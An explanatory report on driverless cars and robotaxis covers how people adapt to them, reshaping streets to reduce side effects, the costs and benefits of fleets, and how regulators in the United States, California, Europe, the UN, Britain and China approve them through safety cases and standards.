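People also change their behaviour in response to a new technology, and designers who overlook this fall into the ripple effect trap. If pedestrians learn that a robotaxi always yields, they may step out in front of it more often. The car's predictions would then be wrong, because they were learned from people who were wary of traffic. Andrus and colleagues suggest that developers respond by looking for designs that encourage cooperation, rather than by building better predictions. They also complain that most research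 treats the effects of driverless cars on roads as more features to model, without asking whether such cars should be the main way people travel. This is an example of the solutionism trap, which is assuming that a technical fix is the right answer to a social problem.

The paper is about how to train graduate students and has no traffic measurements, so it can't show how common these mistakes are. It recommends asking about the traps in reverse order, starting with whether the technical solution is worth building, which would be a useful question for a city that could spend the same money on buses.

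### Should pedestrians behave more predictably?

Developers can also make the environment assumption true by asking people to comply with it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who sat on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, said companies should work with governments to "ask people to be lawful and considerate" instead of building AI to handle cases such as a person on a pogo stick in the road. Gilbert and colleagues take the quotation from a 2018 essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, *Bothersome Bystanders and Self-Driving Cars*.

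Brooks objected that companies had promised cars that would eliminate traffic deaths, but that the promise now seemed to depend on everyone else changing their behavior.

Ng's proposal has some merit, because every traffic system relies on people following rules. RSS also assumes limits on how fast a pedestrian will move, and no car can protect someone who jumps in front of it from behind a van. But small children, people with dementia and people who are drunk are among the least able to behave predictably. A guarantee that assumes they will be lawful and considerate won't cover them, even though they are among the pedestrians who need it most.

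Streets have changed in this way before. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, points out that the idea of a jaywalker appeared only after cars disrupted how people used roads a century ago. "Jay" was slang for an unsophisticated country person, so the word suggested that anyone who crossed in the wrong place didn't know how to behave in a city. Gilbert and colleagues, drawing on Peter Norton's book *Fighting Traffic*, describe how people came to see pedestrians as a problem for cars to avoid, and how pedestrians largely gave up control of the streets.

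Early cars changed who had a right to the road, but that doesn't mean robotaxis will. Early motorists wanted pedestrians out of the way so that they could drive faster. A robotaxi company may want the same, but its cars already stop for people who cross mid-block, and the company can improve them with software. Residents also know how early cars changed pedestrians' right to the road.

Gilbert concludes more broadly that automating driving is closer to politics than to driving. Someone has to decide, for example, whether to redesign stop signs so that cars can recognise them reliably. Engineers can work out which design cameras recognise best, but that doesn't settle whether taxpayers should pay for it.

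### Changing the surroundings on purpose

Some researchers see changing the surroundings as a way to reduce harm. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) reports that Amazon covered skylights in a warehouse to stop glare from confusing its robots. The paper also mentions proposals to put barcodes on traffic signs and redesign roads for driverless cars. One of the reports it cites came from Avery Dennison, which makes materials for road signs.

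Their method involves an actor, such as a driverless car, and a designer, usually a person. The car plans its trip without knowing about its side effects. The designer looks at sample trips, estimates the harm they do, and considers a list of possible changes to the surroundings. The value of a change is

U = (N_before − N_after) − C

where N is the total penalty for side effects and C is the cost of the change. The designer tries the best change first. The car plans again, and the designer keeps the change only if it reduces the side effects and the car's trip doesn't get worse by more than an agreed amount.

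In one of their simulations, cars drive fast over potholes. A deep pothole carries a penalty of 5 for each car that hits it at speed, filling one costs 2, and a lower speed limit costs 0.5 for each pothole in the area. If ten cars hit the same deep pothole, filling it has a net benefit of 10 × 5 − 2, or 48, and the speed limit has a net benefit of 49.5, so the designer would try the speed limit first. But driving slowly doubles the cost of travel in that area, and if this raises the cost of trips beyond what was agreed, the designer fills the pothole instead. Filling it doesn't change the car's plan, because the plan ignores potholes. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that the same is true of any change that affects only features the car ignores.

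In simulations with up to 300 cars, changing the surroundings substantially reduced the side effects. Correcting each car separately sometimes worked about as well when there were few cars, but someone would have had to supervise every car.

The method counts only the costs that somebody puts into C, which on a public street can leave out costs to other people. For example, a fence could stop people crossing between junctions, so that robotaxis no longer brake for them. If 2,000 people a day each walk an extra minute and a half as a result, they lose 50 hours a day in total. A designer who counts only the price of the fence will probably build it, but might not if C also included the walking time. The pothole repair avoids this conflict because it also helps cyclists and bus passengers.

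Saisubramanian and Zilberstein restrict the method to side effects that aren't critical for safety, and they put completing the car's task ahead of reducing side effects. That may be acceptable when the side effect is a bumpy ride, but not when the car blocks an ambulance. They also surveyed people about driverless cars and received 180 usable responses. Of these respondents, 92.5 per cent were willing to help reduce side effects, and 62 per cent of those would have paid 50 dollars. But the survey asked them about installing a pothole sensor on the car, so it measured what users would do to improve their own ride, not whether residents would accept changes to their street.

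### How large are these costs beside the benefits?

Self-driving cars have blocked streets, obstructed emergency crews and caused injuries by braking hard. There is some experimental evidence that they can make traffic smoother, but it comes mostly from a closed track or simulation. The public's loss of control over streets is still a prediction, although the history of jaywalking makes it plausible.

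By Waymo's own figures, its driverless cars had roughly 800 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. If the cars had also blocked a lane 10,000 times over that distance, or once every 27,000 miles, and each time caused the ten-minute stoppage described earlier, people would have lost about 170,000 vehicle-hours, or roughly 200 for each injury crash avoided. Many cities would probably accept that trade-off, even if the cars had actually avoided only half as many injury crashes.

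But the calculation counts every lost hour equally, and a fleet is most likely to block many streets at once during a power cut or disaster, when emergency crews most need to get through. The people who wait may also never use a robotaxi. A city could reasonably welcome the lower injury rate and still insist that the company find a way to clear its cars from the road within minutes.

People who can't drive because of their age, their eyesight or another disability could also travel alone in driverless cars. How much they gain will depend on fares, where the service runs and whether a wheelchair fits in the car. The cars may also add to traffic if they lead people to make more trips, and the distance they drive empty between passengers will add to it too. The Waymo car was empty in almost half of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, which suggests that the cars often drive without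 passengers.

The same person can both benefit and lose out. A woman who has had to give up driving might take a robotaxi to the hospital by herself for the first time in years. If the city then fenced her street to keep the robotaxis moving, she would have to walk further to reach the shop across the road.

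## What do regulators accept in place of a guarantee?

To approve a driverless car, regulators mostly require a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. None of the main approval systems requires proof that the car will be safe on every street, and no company can drive enough miles before launch to measure the car's death rate. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe certification as "a legal, rather than scientific, assessment", in which an independent body checks a system against rules. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

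| Regime | Test | Main evidence | Who checks before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Vehicle meets equipment and crash standards | The maker's own data | The maker; the regulator can audit later |
| California | Permit for each stage | Test miles and a safety case | State motor vehicle department |
| European Union | No unreasonable risk | Tests and the maker's documents | A national approval authority |
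| United Kingdom (not fully in force) | Travels safely and legally without a driver | Tests and the maker's safety case | The transport ministry |
| China | Permission for named roads or areas | Local test record and expert review | City authorities, or ministries for new models |
| UN Regulation 185 (draft) | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a careful human driver | Audit, safety case, tests and monitoring | A national approval authority |

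### Self-certification and permits in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. The law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, and that none yet covers automated driving as a whole. An objective standard is much easier to write for a seat belt, which an engineer can pull with a stated force to see whether it holds, than for driving carefully past a school. A company that adds driving software to an ordinary car therefore needs no federal approval for the software, though NHTSA can investigate it afterwards and order a recall.

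On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had self-certified that the car met every applicable standard. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit covering about 1,000 vehicles. The agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards don't apply, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A maker whose car doesn't meet the standards can seek an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, but Tesla had not applied for one, Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports. The audit is about vehicle standards, so Tesla could pass it without showing how well the car drives.

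Several proposals would change this, but they are not yet law:

- The administration is drafting requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).
- The SELF DRIVE Act would have companies certify their own systems against a safety case and would raise the cap of 2,500 vehicles to 90,000. A House subcommittee passed it by 12 votes to 11. A rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, would make companies define an operational design domain and ban driving outside it. Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) compares the two.
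- A transport bill would make the makers of driverless trucks show that they are at least as safe as human-driven ones. A House committee advanced it by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026), whose headline overstates how far the bill had got. The transport department would then have two years to write the standard.

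California does require permission in advance. Under rules that the state adopted in April 2026 and is phasing in, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. It must drive 50,000 miles in each test phase and prepare a safety case, according to the California DMV. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 0.04 injuries over 50,000 miles, so an injury-free record over that distance is almost no evidence of a low injury rate. The test miles can reveal a car that drives badly every day, but the company must rely on the safety case for the rest of its argument that the car is safe. Robotaxi companies must also meet the separate requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules don't change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty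 Deployment* (2026).

After launch, the DMV can limit a fleet's size and speed, or where and in what weather it drives, without cancelling its permit. This power probably matters more than the 50,000 miles, because the state can use it once evidence from real service comes in, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving.

### Approval in Europe and under the UN rules

European authorities must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires performance tests and documents in which the maker shows that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to passengers and other road users. The regulation also suggests a non-binding figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. A thousand cars would have to drive twelve hours a day for almost seven years without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model meets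 that figure. An authority deciding on a new model therefore has to judge the maker's argument that it is safe.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. Countries in the first treaty, including the United States, decide for themselves whether to bring the rules into national law. The second version, UN Regulation 185, is still a draft and is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026). Even if it is adopted, each country decides whether driverless cars may use its roads (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully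 autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

Both versions require the car to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver" (quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The company must run a safety management system, which auditors inspect, and report serious occurrences once its cars are in service. It must also show that its simulator is a credible model of the road.

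The rules contain hardly any numerical requirements for driving. Sidley quotes a requirement in the draft that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, this requirement depends on what counts as causing a crash, but it includes no formula for deciding that. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN working papers.

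### The United Kingdom and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport ministry authorise a vehicle that can travel "safely and legally" without a person watching the road. Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. Ministers must write safety principles with the aim that the cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they should make Britain's roads safer. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. A separate permit scheme covers passenger services, including pilot services before then.

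Chinese cities permit robotaxis on particular roads or in particular areas, mostly under national rules from 2021. There is no single national licence. Before a car can carry people in a trial service, it must have driven itself in that area for at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres without a traffic offence or a crash for which it was responsible. This is an even weaker statistical test than California's, but the car has to pass it on the streets where it will carry passengers. In 2023 the national ministries launched a programme for new production models with higher levels of automation. The carmaker and the operator apply together, and the ministries review the vehicle before a limited trial on the road.

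### One claim in a safety case

A safety case starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Suppose a company claims that, within its operational design domain, its car poses no unreasonable risk to a child who runs out from behind a parked van. Part of the argument might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining question |
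|---|---|---|
| The car slows where a van could hide a child | Speed records from streets near schools | How fast can a hidden child run? |
| It detects the child within 0.3 seconds | Track tests with dummies, and simulation | Do the dummies represent real children? |
| It then slows by at least 7 metres per second every second | Brake tests and maintenance records | What happens on a wet road? |
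| The company finds and corrects failures | Reports from cars in service | How many children would be hit first? |

If all four sub-claims hold, the braking theorem from the start of the report helps support the main claim. But someone still has to decide whether these four are enough. The list doesn't include, for example, a child on a scooter or a driver behind who can't stop in time.

Someone also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose the car detects the dummy in time in all of 3,000 independent track tests. The company can then claim with 95 per cent confidence that late detections happen in less than one in 1,000 encounters. If the fleet meets a real child in that situation once every 100,000 miles and drives 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's current pace, it has 2,000 of these encounters a year, so the test results are compatible with about two late detections a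 year. The regulator has to judge whether that risk is unreasonable, because no calculation can settle it.

The UN's draft guidance leaves much of this judgement to the company and the authority. One proposal on testing how cars respond when they can't continue would have the maker justify its number of test scenarios, but removes earlier references to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Under another, a performance problem is an unreasonable risk only if it presents an unreasonable risk given its frequency and severity. This is circular, although frequency and severity are sensible things to consider. The definition of a road user is also unsettled. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

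### What the technical standards ask about unknown hazards

Most of the standards that Fisher and colleagues reviewed in 2020 barely covered autonomy or uncertainty. Three standards now address these topics directly, but they are generally voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires them.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a robotaxi driving into a flood with all its sensors working. The standard divides situations into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer redesigns the car or restricts its use to deal with known hazards, and searches for unknown ones through analysis and testing. This continues until the remaining risk meets a criterion that the developer has set and justified.

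Statisticians can estimate how often cars will meet kinds of hazard that never appeared in testing. Suppose test cars meet 20 kinds of hazard exactly once each in two million miles. A standard estimate is that in the next two million miles they will have about 20 encounters with kinds they didn't meet in the first two million, or one every 100,000 miles. A fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter would have about 500 such encounters, some of them with the same new kind of hazard. The estimate assumes that the roads and traffic stay the same, and it doesn't show how dangerous the new hazards will be.

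UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case covering the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and the people who support it. It gives developers long lists of things to consider but sets no target crash rate. The developer must have the case assessed independently and choose measurements, such as how often the car detects pedestrians late, that would reveal false claims in the case once the car is in service.

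Near misses could also serve as warnings. An EU study described by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a study of human drivers. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This distance is a useful signal, but crashes are so rare that most warnings based on it would still be false alarms, and driverless cars may crash in different ways than human drivers do.

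ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers learned components. Developers who follow it state what a network must do, check that the training and test data suit that purpose, and argue that the remaining errors won't make the car unacceptably dangerous. It also covers monitoring after release. It does not require the kind of proof that a network verifier attempts. Even this safety argument is harder to make for end-to-end networks, because they may have no separate pedestrian detector to assess. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group consider special requirements for these networks, citing the difficulty of reproducing their decisions and tracing the cause of a crash.

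Changes to the car can also invalidate a safety case. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss et al., 2020) says that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. After the update that led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses, for example, evidence that the cars had previously stayed stopped no longer supported the claim that they would.

### Is it enough to be safer than the average driver?

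People who want to admit self-driving cars quickly argue that delay costs lives. Reason cites some 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, attributes most of them to human error, and says a patchwork of 34 state laws slows companies down. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument more carefully in a 2017 study for RAND. In most of the futures they modelled, admitting cars only 10 per cent safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting for cars that were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

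Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, and the law professor William Widen accept that better average safety matters, but they also want limits on moving risk onto vulnerable groups, careless driving that would make a human driver liable, and repeated harms that the company could have prevented. Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would injure 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total serious injuries would fall by 40 per cent, but the risk to pedestrians, who may never ride in the cars, would rise by a third.

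A supporter of the average test can reply that refusing the cars would leave 40 more people injured every year. That harm is serious, but the city may have a third option, such as lower speeds near crossings, that keeps most of the benefit. The conflict is also hypothetical for Waymo at present, which reports large reductions in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists as well as to people in cars.

The average test is also hard to apply before launch, because most of the miles it needs come afterward. It is therefore better suited to deciding how fast a fleet may grow than whether it may start. Testing limits for particular groups takes even more miles. If one in six people killed on the road is a pedestrian, it takes about six times as many miles to support the same claim about pedestrian deaths. Careless driving is much easier to check, since one video can show a car passing a stopped school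 bus. It makes sense for regulators to enforce basic driving rules from the first day and apply the statistical tests as miles accumulate.

The UN and British tests already set a standard above the average driver by referring to a careful one. If careful drivers crash 40 per cent less often than average, a car that crashes 20 per cent less often than average fails. But proposed UN guidance, as described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets companies explain how they apply the careful-driver standard and doesn't treat any one approach as better by default. Two cars could therefore pass the same test by very different standards. One company might compare its cars with crash data from selected drivers, while another checks whether its cars behave as a careful person would.

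### Who counts a blocked street?

Federal crash reporting in the United States doesn't capture a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything. China's minimum requirement for trial services is likewise based on offences and crashes, though cities can add conditions. California's new rules also require data on hard braking and on cars that become immobilised. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026).

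In Britain, before a service begins, ministers considering a passenger permit must consult the emergency services and road authorities that the permit is likely to affect substantially. But the Act doesn't limit how long a car may block a street.

The draft UN regulation requires that cars not disrupt traffic unreasonably. A British proposal for the guidance explains that normal interaction, such as slowing for a light or waiting to turn, doesn't break this requirement. A whole fleet stopping at once is harder to deal with. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that companies have a recovery plan for fleet-level failures, and Britain suggested considering rules for what a car must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Both ideas are for later amendments.

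China's 2023 national guidance addresses part of this problem by calling for at least one remote safety worker for every three fully driverless taxis. In the earlier power-cut example, ten people needed 50 minutes to answer 1,000 cars. At China's ratio, 334 people would answer them all in a minute and a half, if the data connection still worked.
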